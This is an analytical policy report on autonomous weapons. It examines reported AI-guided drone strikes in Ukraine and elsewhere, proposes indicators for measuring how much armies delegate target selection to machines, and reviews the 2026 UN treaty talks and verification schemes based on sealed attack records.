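Accounts of the rule behind this position differ. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that rule would forbid terminal guidance, which the defence ministry openly tests and promotes. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, which fits Ukrainian practice better. That ban might still allow a drone to find and destroy a tank by itself, even though doing so would kill the crew.

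The rule may not last. Officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing with defence companies how it might relax the rule. In an earlier New York Times article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine wanted to stimulate "every stage of autonomy". In July 2026, shortly after losing his post as defence minister, he told the newspaper that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous systems.

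Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile news site's summary of New York Times reporting, places these tests in Crimea and says nobody has reported deaths from them. A government can test such drones in combat and still truthfully say it doesn't field them, if "field" means regularly issue them to units, but for measuring delegation, an attack during a test counts as much as any other.

### The V2U and a single expert

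Evidence about Russia's V2U drone comes mainly from Ukrainian sources. In September 2025, Ukrainian media reported that the drone no longer needed a communication channel and that it had attacked groups of people, including at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects six of these articles.

Three of the six articles name the same person in their headlines, so they are not six independent accounts. He is "Flash", the nickname of Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio. He may well be right, since he follows Russian drones closely. But the OECD's entry gives no date or place for the attack on the market, and no details that would show whether the software picked out a crowd or a planner sent the drone to the market's coordinates. The entry lists both death and injury as harms, while the article summaries mention only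 attacks and injuries.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The attack of 6 July 2026 left more evidence than any of these. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026) had reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was using large numbers of an autonomous version of its Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone, in the region. The source was again Beskrestnov. Ukrainians were therefore describing these drones before they had the deaths as a reason to do so.

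*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, examines an attack that killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. It cites Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage, who concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to one particular gas station and choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

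The conclusion depends on several clues, some from the drones in flight and some from the debris. No single clue establishes it.

| Clue | What it counts against | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator | A pilot with a radio link | A cable, preset coordinates or onboard targeting |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Live video sent to a pilot by radio | A cable, a fully preset flight or onboard targeting |
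| A camera | Very little | Piloting, navigation, terminal guidance or target selection |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | A simple drone that can't process images | Navigation, terminal guidance or target selection |
| Stored images of the terrain | Dependence on a pilot to find the way | Any method of choosing the final target |
| Code showing the types of object to attack | A drone that can only fly to coordinates | Doubt about whether this function was working on the day |

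The two radio clues support each other. An explosion might tear off an antenna, and a detector might miss an unusual frequency, but both are unlikely to happen to every drone in a group. Without radio, a person could pilot a drone only through a fibre-optic cable. That requires a spool, which investigators would probably notice in a drone that had landed intact.

How long a drone flew without a radio link also matters, because a drone with terminal guidance can lose its link near the end of its flight and still follow the vehicle its pilot marked. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the average range of onboard target recognition at about one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. A drone built without an antenna could not have received a pilot's choice of target by radio at any point in its flight.

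The code on the Nvidia module seems to be better evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the module itself, which Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper was "the best proof." Investigators have found such modules in several types of Russian weapon, they cost a few hundred dollars, and a drone could use one just to compare the ground below with stored pictures. The software determines whether a drone only finds its way to a gas station or also looks for a propane tank when it arrives. Russia had not encrypted the module, so Ukrainian experts could read the code.

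#### What people chose and what the machine chose

People chose the city, the gas station, the time of launch and the classes of object that the software learned to recognise. The drone picked one object of those classes within the station, a far smaller area than the stretch of front in Kokhanovskyy's account. The drone still fits the ICRC definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody had selected the particular tank or pump.

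Two of the newspaper's sources described this arrangement in opposite terms. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said machines were making decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a "preprogrammed tool" trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Minaiev's description applies to the choice of a tank, and Kushnikov's to the choices people made before launch.

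The machine's choice of target probably did not cause the deaths. The drone crashed into a wall on its way to the station and exploded. It may not have selected a target by then, and no one has suggested that it selected the three people. A drone given only the station's coordinates could have hit the same wall. Software was steering the drone, with no pilot to turn it away, but people had made the decision to attack a civilian gas station.

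#### How strong the evidence is

Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both were Jetson Orins. This identification is the only part of the technical case that a company outside Ukraine has confirmed, and it covers the hardware but not the code.

Meduza noticed that the published photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people. Readers have to trust the investigators' account of its wreckage or assume that it matched the intact drones. That assumption is reasonable, since Ukraine had found similar debris before 6 July, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. It would be less reasonable if Russia was testing several versions at once.

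Ukraine is also at war with the country it accuses, and benefits when foreign readers learn that American chips guide Russian weapons. Its physical evidence is still worth considering, but would be more convincing if someone else examined it. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, has already studied other downed Russian drones. With a copy of the software, such a firm could run it on pictures of the gas station and see which objects the software marked.

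Despite these reservations, Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented of the four cases. Based on the public evidence, Russia likely used drones there that could choose an object by themselves, but it is less certain what the fatal drone did in its last seconds.

### Which killing was the first

Journalists have announced the first autonomous killing several times. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said Libya would probably be the first known case of a machine-learning weapon being used to kill, "if confirmed". In 2026 some outlets called the Ukrainian test the first. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) then reported another first, covering only civilian deaths from Russian drones. Ruberry's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), omitted the limits on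 the drone's autonomy, although people had chosen the gas station.

| Case | What the machine reportedly chose | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Vehicles or soldiers in a retreating force | Two paragraphs by a UN panel |
| Near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Anything it recognised in an area | The supplier's account |
| V2U, by September 2025 | Groups of people | Ukrainian reports, largely from one specialist |
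| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | An object at a gas station | Radio silence, intact drones and code that officials described |

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons could count as the first. If it covers any device that attacks without a person choosing the victim, landmines came first by a long way. If the weapon has to search for its target, the Harpy is a candidate. The UN panel's list of weapons in Libya includes a Harpy alongside the Kargu-2, but hardly anybody reported the Harpy's inclusion as a milestone. The four recent cases stand out only if the definition also requires software that recognises people or objects in images.

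Which case someone chooses then depends on their standard of proof. Someone who accepts the UN panel's description and infers deaths from it will choose Libya. Someone who wants a named participant to say that the drones killed people will choose the Ukrainian test. Someone who wants physical evidence will choose Zaporizhzhia, but will have to count deaths from a crash on the way to the target. None of the four cases has both an independent examination of the weapon that killed and proof that its software selected the victim.

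The date of the first autonomous attack is a poor measure of how much decision-making armies delegate to machines. It would be the same whether an army tested one such attack in 2024 or went on to carry out a hundred a week.

### Why the surviving evidence is a biased sample

Investigators learn most from drones that fail, because a warhead that works destroys the computer. Suppose Russia sends 1,000 piloted and 1,000 autonomous drones at a city, and 2% of the piloted drones and 10% of the autonomous ones land intact. Investigators would recover 20 piloted and 100 autonomous drones, so 83% of the intact wreckage would be autonomous, although only half the drones sent were. If engineers then cut the failure rate of the autonomous drones to 1%, investigators would recover only 10 of them, even if Russia still sent 1,000.

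Where drones fall also affects who can study them. Ukraine can collect Russian drones from its cities, but its own drones come down mostly in Russian-held territory. A laboratory examined the Zaporizhzhia drones and a newspaper reported on them, while the tests in Crimea are known from a few sentences by a former minister. A list of documented cases would therefore make Russia appear to delegate more even if both sides delegated equally.

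Published videos are selected differently. Armed forces choose which ones to release, and they have little reason to show a drone attacking the wrong vehicle. Companies prefer footage in which their software performs well. Companies also change their claims to suit the audience, as STM did when a feature it had promoted became the basis of an accusation.

Missing records are a larger problem, because delegation causes them. When a pilot steers a drone, the ground station can store the video, the time of the attack and the name of the person who made it. A drone without a link sends nothing back, and whatever it stored usually burns with it. Small Wars Journal warns that the lack of records will make violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The lack of video also worsens the undercount in tallies that require it. If an army replaced 1,000 piloted strikes a month with strikes by drones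 that choose their own targets and send no video, its count of confirmed hits could fall by as many as 1,000 even though it attacked just as often.

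## Indicators that would follow delegation

An army could measure how much it delegates by noting in its record of each attack whether the last human choice was a particular object or point, or only a class of targets or an area.

### The delegated share

The delegated share, a new measure, is the percentage of attacks in which people chose only a class of target or an area, and a device's sensors determined which object the weapon hit. The idea comes from a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, in which Boulanin and colleagues explain that autonomous weapons are hard to control because the surroundings trigger them, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike.

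The condition about sensors keeps ordinary artillery out of the count. A gunner who shells a wood to hit whatever is inside also chooses only an area, but chance rather than a sensor determines what the shells hit. Without the condition, an army that replaced massed shelling with piloted drones would seem to have taken back thousands of decisions from machines, even though no machine had made them.

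In practice an analyst would work weapon by weapon:

delegated share = (*n*₁ × *s*₁ + *n*₂ × *s*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

*n* is the number of attacks with one kind of weapon, and *s* is the fraction of those attacks in which the weapon selected the target. *s* is 0 for piloted drones and 1 for mines. For an anti-radiation missile such as the HARM, *s* could be anything between 0 and 1, depending on how often crews fired the missile at a radar that had not yet begun to transmit.

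The next table applies the formula to an imaginary army. Each munition that explodes counts as one attack.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Shells | 800 | 300 |
| Piloted drones | 100 | 650 |
| Mine detonations | 100 | 30 |
| Self-selecting drones | 0 | 20 |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drones as a share of attacks | 10% | 67% |
| Delegated share | 10% | 5% |

Drones rise from a tenth of attacks to two thirds, but the delegated share halves because the army gave up mines faster than it adopted drones that select their own targets. Ukraine's drone share is already 95% by the figure Thomas quotes, so it could hardly rise even if pilots handed over every choice of target.

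The delegated share in the example falls only if mines are counted. If they are excluded, as in the Pentagon's directive, the share rises from 0 of 900 attacks to 20 of 970, or 2.1%. There is a good case for including them. Lundgren and Wood note that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers landmines, and Conn and colleagues cite anti-personnel mines as proof that an automated function can be ethically troubling without any AI. But the total would mislead someone who wants to know whether new software is taking over target selection. The army should publish the two shares separately, showing that mines fell from 10% of attacks to 3% while self-selecting drones rose from nothing to 2%.

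Mines also complicate yearly counts. Some of the 30 detonations in year two probably come from mines laid in year one or earlier, and mines laid in year two may go off a decade later. Counting by the date of the explosion shows when people were exposed to the machine's choice. To see what commanders were delegating in a given year, we would have to count by the date of the order, but nobody could finish that count until every mine had exploded or been cleared.

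A coder also needs to know the weapon's mode at the moment of the strike. Lundgren and Wood imagine missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance flight whose human overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" after they find the enemy. A coder who looked only at the launch order would find no delegation.

Some attacks will be impossible to classify. For example, the autonomous guidance system that Kryzhanivska mentions in the December strike on Kyiv may have selected targets or only navigated without satellites. Giving a range for such cases is better than guessing. If *M* attacks were clearly delegated, *U* are unclear and *N* is the total, the delegated share lies between *M* ÷ *N* and (*M* + *U*) ÷ *N*. If 50 of the 650 drones listed as piloted in year two might have chosen their own targets, the range is 5% to 10%, and the army can no longer be sure that its delegated share fell.

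### What the share leaves out

The share would be 5% in year two whether the 20 self-selecting drones hit empty missile launchers or crowded buses. It would rise to 37% without anyone else being hurt if the army's ships automatically shot down 500 incoming missiles that year, because 550 of 1,500 attacks would then be delegated.

Boulanin and colleagues treat people and objects differently because a soldier can surrender from one moment to the next. They think weapons aimed at people are likely to need close human involvement in all circumstances. Weapons aimed at objects might need no supervisor in some narrow cases, such as where the user can be confident that no civilians are at risk. The delegated share should therefore be reported as at least two figures, one for attacks on people and on vehicles or buildings with people inside, and one for all other attacks.

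Sorting attacks by what they hit would be safer than sorting them by what the weapon can do. The UN expert group's 2026 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon requires that it be able to attack in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood point out that this still covers many weapons designed only to hit objects, since debris from a missile shot down over a town can kill.

The share also doesn't measure how well the machine tells military targets from civilian objects. A mine that reacts to anything above 10 kilograms and a drone that recognises one type of tank each add one to the count. Tests could measure this, though their results don't transfer easily to other settings. Suppose a test range holds 40 military vehicles and 160 civilian ones, and a munition's software accepts 36 of the military vehicles and 4 of the civilian ones as targets. Nine in ten of its selections are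 right. On a road with 10 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones, the same error rates would produce 9 right selections and about 5 wrong ones, so only about two thirds would be right, because a larger share of the vehicles are civilian. Even perfect recognition would not make every selection right, because a target profile describes an object's technical features, and an ambulance crew may be using a captured army truck.

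A third omission may be the largest. Suppose that in year two software had proposed the targets of 500 of the 650 piloted drone attacks. A pilot marked each target, so none of the 500 counts as delegated. Boulanin and colleagues offer a way to record the difference, adapted from work by Daniele Amoroso and others, which sorts attacks by how the user deliberates:

- Type 1: the user deliberates about the target before every use of force.
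- Type 2: the system lists targets and the user chooses among them.
- Type 3: the system selects a target and the user has to approve the attack.
- Type 4: the system selects and attacks, but the user can veto it.

Mines need a fifth category, for weapons that nobody can stop. Under this scheme, year two has 450 attacks of type 1 (the shells and the other 150 piloted drones), 500 of types 2 and 3, 20 of type 4 if the self-selecting drones keep their links, and 30 in the fifth category.

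Boulanin and colleagues warn that if the user rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, a system of type 2 or 3 is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. In the example, the delegated share is 5% if pilots properly examined all 500 proposals, but 55% (550 of 1,000) if they examined none. This is by far the largest uncertainty in the example, so the army should publish the software-proposed share (here 50%) beside the delegated share.

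*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a civilian framework for supply-chain software, uses logged events to measure both how many tasks the software generates by itself and how often it consults someone outside while carrying them out. The framework measures how responsibilities are divided, not how well the software decides, and a measure of military delegation should do the same. The military measure would also share the framework's weakness, because a log records that a consultation took place but not whether anyone thought about the answer.

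### Turning limits into numbers

Boulanin and colleagues propose controls on the weapon's parameters, the environment where it operates, and how people interact with it. They present these as rules for armed forces to adopt, but most can also serve as measurements, because a limit on hours or area is already a quantity. The table converts them into measurements and gives made-up values for a search drone and a simple anti-personnel mine.

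| Control | As a quantity | Search drone | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | What triggers an attack | One type of launcher | Anything above 10 kg |
| Duration | Time during which it can strike | 30 minutes | Years |
| Area | Ground on which it can strike | 4 km² | Under 1 m² |
| Effects | Number of warheads and their radius | One, 10 m | One, a few metres |
| Fail-safe | Share of tests in which it shuts down at its limits | 98% | None fitted |
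| Environment | Share of active time in which somebody checks for civilians | 100% | 0% |
| Supervision | Time in which a veto would work | 6 seconds | None |

The mine has a much smaller area, so an army that reported only the area of its autonomous weapons could make minefields look the most tightly controlled. The quantities therefore have to be read together. Boulanin and colleagues make a similar point about the limits themselves, saying that the longer a weapon operates, the narrower its target profile and area should be.

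One way to combine area, duration and profile is to estimate how many objects the weapon could have chosen from. This measure is also new. A drone that searches one square kilometre for a type of launcher has no real choice if only one such launcher is there. A drone told to attack any truck in 100 square kilometres, with three trucks in each square kilometre, has 300 candidates, and more will drive in while it searches. The number of candidates measures discretion more directly than the area or the duration does. Most estimates would be rough, because commanders seldom need a drone to search for targets whose locations they already know.

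The supervision row requires more care than the others. The time available for a veto is the operator's warning time minus the delay before the weapon responds. Boulanin and colleagues report that this delay, called latency, can range from milliseconds to minutes. With ten seconds' warning and a four-second delay, the operator has six seconds to understand the situation and react, but with a one-minute delay, any veto would take effect too late.

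The number of supervisors is measurable as well. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under the formula, one drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. If two operators watch over all ten, the army has about a tenth of the recommended staff. Murphy and Burke also found that too many people make coordination inefficient and expose operators to needless risk. The formula would rule out large swarms almost by definition, so it works better as a benchmark than as a requirement.

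Diplomats have been discussing several of the same quantities. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page that tracks the UN talks, the expert group called on states in its 2023 report to limit types of targets, duration and scope. The group's draft text, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), adds the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out autonomously and a defined perimeter for its operation. The advocacy group Article 36 wants a legal duty to control the time, duration and location of any use. Armies that accepted such limits would have to set these values before each mission, so recording them would take little extra work.

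### Time, staff and errors

The time and distance from the last human choice to impact seem to be natural measures of how far a person was from the result. Time matters because the situation can change, for example if civilians arrive or soldiers surrender. Martyshchenko reports a Ukrainian case in which software can spot a target from a kilometre away. A drone flying at 100 km/h would take 36 seconds to cover that distance after its pilot had accepted the target.

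The time between launch and strike is a sign of delegation only for attacks where a person chose a class of target or an area. A weapon can fly for a long time and still hit the building a person chose, while a drone that selects its own target may strike two minutes after launch. Distance travelled is an even weaker sign, since a shell may travel 20 kilometres to a chosen point and a mine doesn't travel at all.

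The average is also a poor summary. If the 30 mines that exploded in year two had each been in the ground for five years, they alone would raise the average time for all 1,000 attacks to 55 days, although most attacks took seconds or minutes. Reporting the median, and reporting mines separately, would avoid this.

When software proposes targets, indicators need to measure the quality of the human part in the decision. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide that 49 specialists helped to write, defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate in time, and to act in a way that affects the system's use. The guide distinguishes high-quality agency from nominal agency. Errors caught in review are evidence of understanding, staff time is evidence of deliberation, and a veto that works in time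 is evidence of the capacity to act.

Staff time per approved target is the total time that reviewers spend divided by the number of targets they approve. It can mislead because it rises when reviewers reject more targets, even if they spend no longer on each one. If reviewers spend 100 hours examining 1,000 proposed targets and approve 900, the figure is 6 minutes 40 seconds. If they approve only 500, it is 12 minutes. Dividing by targets examined gives six minutes in both cases, though even this measure is informative only when the time is very short.

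The share of planted errors that reviewers catch in an exercise is better evidence. Because it comes from a test rather than from the war, it should be reported alongside the software-proposed share, not multiplied by it.

### What forces can do and may do

Outsiders can sometimes use brochures, contracts and wreckage to estimate the share of fielded units whose software can select targets. That share sets an upper limit on the share of attacks delegated to machines only if the analyst weights units by how much they are used. Suppose 2,000 of an army's 10,000 drones can select targets, and those 2,000 carry out 3,000 of its 5,000 drone attacks. Only 20% of the drones can select targets, but up to 60% of the attacks could be delegated.

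Formal rules on who may authorise what provide a different kind of evidence. An analyst could record the lowest rank that may approve a strike on a target proposed by software, or that may launch a weapon in search mode, and note each change. If authority moves from a general to a battalion commander and then to a drone team, no decision has yet passed to a machine, but more people can now delegate to one, and they are probably busier. Rules can also change before practice does, so they may give early warning. For example, the Israeli military's reported relaxation of the rule for confirming Lavender's predictions loosened the check on every later target at once.

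Counting the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons is less promising. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study from the American research organisation CNA, reported that nobody had put forward a weapon that needed such a review in the nine years since the Pentagon introduced them. The count would have stayed at zero while American crews operated air defences that had automatic modes but were exempt from review.

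### Judging the indicators

The table rates each candidate. Validity means how closely the indicator would follow the delegation of target selection.

| Indicator | Origin | Validity | Visibility from open sources | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated share | New | High, but omits software used earlier | Low, since it requires the weapon's mode | Moderate: log a search as an attack on a chosen group |
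| Software-proposed share | Adapted from supply-chain research | High for earlier steps, if review quality is known | Very low | Easy: have an analyst re-enter the proposal |
| Target types, duration and area | SIPRI and ICRC | High for discretion, if read together | Low for missions, fair for technical limits | Moderate: record narrower limits than the crew set |
| Supervision and veto time | SIPRI and ICRC | Medium, since a chance to act may go unused | Low | Easy: name supervisors who have no time to supervise |
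| Time and distance to impact | Adapted from SIPRI and ICRC | Low, unless the choice was a class or an area | Fair, from known speeds and ranges | Moderate: log an early choice as a late one |
| Staff time per target | Reports on targeting | Low, except when very short | Low, mostly from leaks | Easy: leave files open |
| Errors caught in review | Experiments on automation bias | High in exercises, lower in combat | Very low | Moderate: plant obvious errors |
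| Share of units able to select targets | Weapon databases | Low, sets an upper limit if weighted by use | Fair | Easy: remove software and reinstall it later |
| Formal authority | Military directives | Low to medium, since practice may differ | Good where governments publish it | Easy: grant exceptions in secret |

The indicators that are easiest for outsiders to see are mostly the less valid ones. Equipment and written rules leave public traces, whereas the mode of a weapon and the origin of a target are recorded only in military logs, if anywhere. An outside researcher can therefore set bounds on the delegated share but can rarely calculate it. An army could calculate its own share if it kept the logs. Stumborg and colleagues list such logs among their 13 categories of risk, which contain 565 questions for buyers and commanders to ask about an autonomous system. That checklist may suit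 the purchase of one weapon, but it is too long for comparing armies every year.

### One index or several numbers

There are reasonable arguments for combining the indicators into a single score. Newspapers and parliaments can follow one number more easily than nine, and a government that publishes nine can draw attention to whichever one improved. Strength on one indicator can also make up for weakness on another. The Future of Life Institute argues that strong human direction before launch can reduce the need for monitoring during the attack, and vice versa. If people fix a weapon's target, timing and method in advance, it is under control without a supervisor, so an analyst who looked only at supervision would rate it too harshly.

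The trouble is how much of one thing should make up for a lack of another. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score human control over cyber weapons on five components, each from 0 to 1:

score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Nayak and colleagues set the pass mark at the score of a system that only just meets their reading of the laws of war. For a target with an 85% chance of being civilian, the pass mark is 0.875, and this borderline system has an override score of about 0.93. A system that scores 1 on every other component but only 0.60 on override would get 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. It would pass, although people's ability to stop it falls far below the standard. Nayak and colleagues give this example and conclude that users must also check each component separately.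 Once users do that, the total score adds little.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are a design choice, and they found no published study in which experts had set weights for these components. They also give a component the lowest score when public reports don't cover it, so a secretive state would seem to exercise less human control than an open one with identical weapons.

In the imaginary army, whether an index shows delegation rising or falling depends on its weights. Suppose software proposed no targets in year one, so the software-proposed share rose from 0% to 50% while the delegated share fell from 10% to 5%. An index that weights the two equally rises from 5% to 27.5%, while one that gives the delegated share 95% of the weight falls from 9.5% to 7.25%. The index falls only if the delegated share has more than about 91% of the weight, and an analyst cannot determine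 the right weight from facts about the army.

Every year, armies could publish a short profile containing a fixed list of numbers. This would deal with the worry about selective reporting and wouldn't need weights. The imaginary army's profile might look like this, with made-up figures for the search drones and the exercise.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by mines | 10% | 3% |
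| Attacks by other weapons that selected their targets | 0% | 2% |
| Median search time and area for those weapons | None used | 30 minutes, 4 km² |
| Attacks on targets that software proposed | 0% | 50% |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught in an exercise | No software to test | 60% |
| Sound files that reviewers wrongly rejected | No software to test | 5% |

A profile can still support some rankings. In the cyber study, an imaginary well-governed system scores higher than every real operation whatever the weights, because its lowest component score, 0.85, is above the highest that any real operation achieved, 0.70. Similarly, one army clearly delegates more than another if it does so on every line of the profile. The two years in the table can't be ranked that way, because the army left fewer choices to mines in year two but more to software. Ranking them requires a reason to give one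 of those changes more weight than the other.

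## How a treaty could check the indicators

When a government publishes a yearly profile of how much its army delegates to machines, others have to trust its figures. A treaty could require governments to report such figures and let outsiders check them, which diplomats call verification. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not agree on whether the rules would be binding.

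### Where the UN talks stand

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

Between 2024 and 2026 the convention's expert group met for 30 days and agreed on a list of elements that an international instrument might contain. A review conference in November had to decide what to do with the list. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, who was to chair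 the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference ended early on 21 November after a night of negotiation. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the chair, Julien Thöni, said the parties would start drafting an instrument over the next two years. They did not agree to negotiate a protocol. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the expert group will later recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The work could therefore end in a treaty, guidelines or another impasse.

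Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of governments that wanted a stronger outcome. Some, including New Zealand, would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

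At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia held up the talks with a dispute over observers' rights when the review conference opened.

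The United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. In September it praised the expert group's text and asked for several more years of work, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to these weapons, which it called a transparency measure.

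China said much less. It welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the convention and wanted the next mandate to be based on consensus. These positions are compatible with either accepting or blocking a binding treaty.

Singapore's delegate warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. This is a particular problem for verification, because inspectors can ask for records only from governments that have agreed to keep them.

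### What the 2026 text says about human control

The expert group defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting on 4 September, the group's chair explained that neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's main function matters. The chair then distinguished attacking a particular formation that personnel have identified from attacking a class of targets within which the system determines which objects to hit. Only the second counts as autonomous, a distinction that closely matches the one behind the delegated share.

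During the drafting, one delegation objected to wording about the moment of engagement. According to another United Nations transcript, it argued that the essential question is who determines the target, not precisely when. This argument fits a cruise missile, whose target a person may choose an hour before impact.

The text recognises that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control, and that people cannot transfer their accountability to a machine. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control or the sharing of source code or training data.

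An earlier, more demanding draft included limits on target type, time, area and number of attacks, a way to deactivate the weapon, and a guarantee that only a human could change its targets or mission, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Norway's delegate said that the final version omits human authorisation for significant changes to the mission or targets. It also omits the requirement that weapons be reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable.

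Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a system did and on whose orders. Its removal matters most for verification, because nothing else in the draft came as close to a duty to keep logs. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had urged states to keep traceability, and Brazil, Ireland and Mexico regretted its loss. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considers the final text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

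The chair's summary of the report mentions no international inspectors. France's delegate did list "verification measures" among its contents, without explaining them.

### Why counting missiles is easier

Earlier arms treaties mostly relied on counting objects. New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged lists, gave each missile an identifying number and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. They could also use satellites to watch for new silos, which take years to build.

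New START also used a proxy, counting each bomber as one warhead no matter how many bombs it could carry. Negotiators accepted this inaccurate count because both sides could check it.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited five kinds of equipment, including tanks and combat aircraft. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that states supplied photographs of each type and, for tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Inspectors could compare a vehicle with the photograph of its type, and a vehicle they identified as a tank would still be one after they left.

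A software update can change a drone's mode overnight. Suppose inspectors visit a depot on Monday and find 5,000 drones whose software requires a pilot to choose each target. On Tuesday technicians load a search mode that lets every drone select its own targets. The number of drones, their cameras and their processors stay the same. Altmann concludes that confirming a drone's mode in advance is virtually impossible, even if an army let inspectors read its software, which it would probably refuse to do.

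A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But Altmann notes that about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. Small attack drones have also made such a ban harder to check, since soldiers can strap an explosive to an ordinary quadcopter.

Counting weapons by type would still help with some rules. A treaty could limit the number of drones that carry image-recognition equipment, which would cap the number that could select targets.

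### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of weapons beforehand. Altmann's later article describes the scheme, which works as follows:

1. The treaty requires a human to control each attack by an uncrewed weapon, and the army names an accountable operator and an accountable commander.
2. A "black box" at the control station records what the operator sees, the commands, both people's identities and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It covers the period from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to attack. A second black box, on the weapon, records when it fires.
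3. A computer calculates a short code, the cryptographic fingerprint, from each record. Separate "glass boxes" store the codes and their times.
4. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its code to the weapon, which stores it. This shows that the two had a working link.
5. An international treaty organisation collects the codes, during inspections or over a secure channel. The army keeps the records themselves.
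6. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks, which it picks at random or because something about them looks suspicious. It recalculates the codes, compares them with those it already holds, and examines whether a person controlled the attack.

A one-way drone destroys its own black box when it strikes, so it sends its information to the control station beforehand, and the station calculates and stores both codes.

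The fingerprint works like a checksum. In a simple version, a computer multiplies each letter's number in the alphabet by the letter's place in the word and adds the results. TANK gives 20 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 14 × 3 + 11 × 4 = 108, while TALK gives 102. Someone who has the number 108 can tell that TALK is not the original word, but cannot recover TANK from the number alone.

This toy version is easy to cheat because many other words also give 108. Real fingerprint functions, called hash functions, are designed so that nobody can find a second file with the same code. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single pixel of a video produces a completely different code. An army that has submitted a code therefore can't replace the video later, and the organisation can't work out from the code what the video shows.

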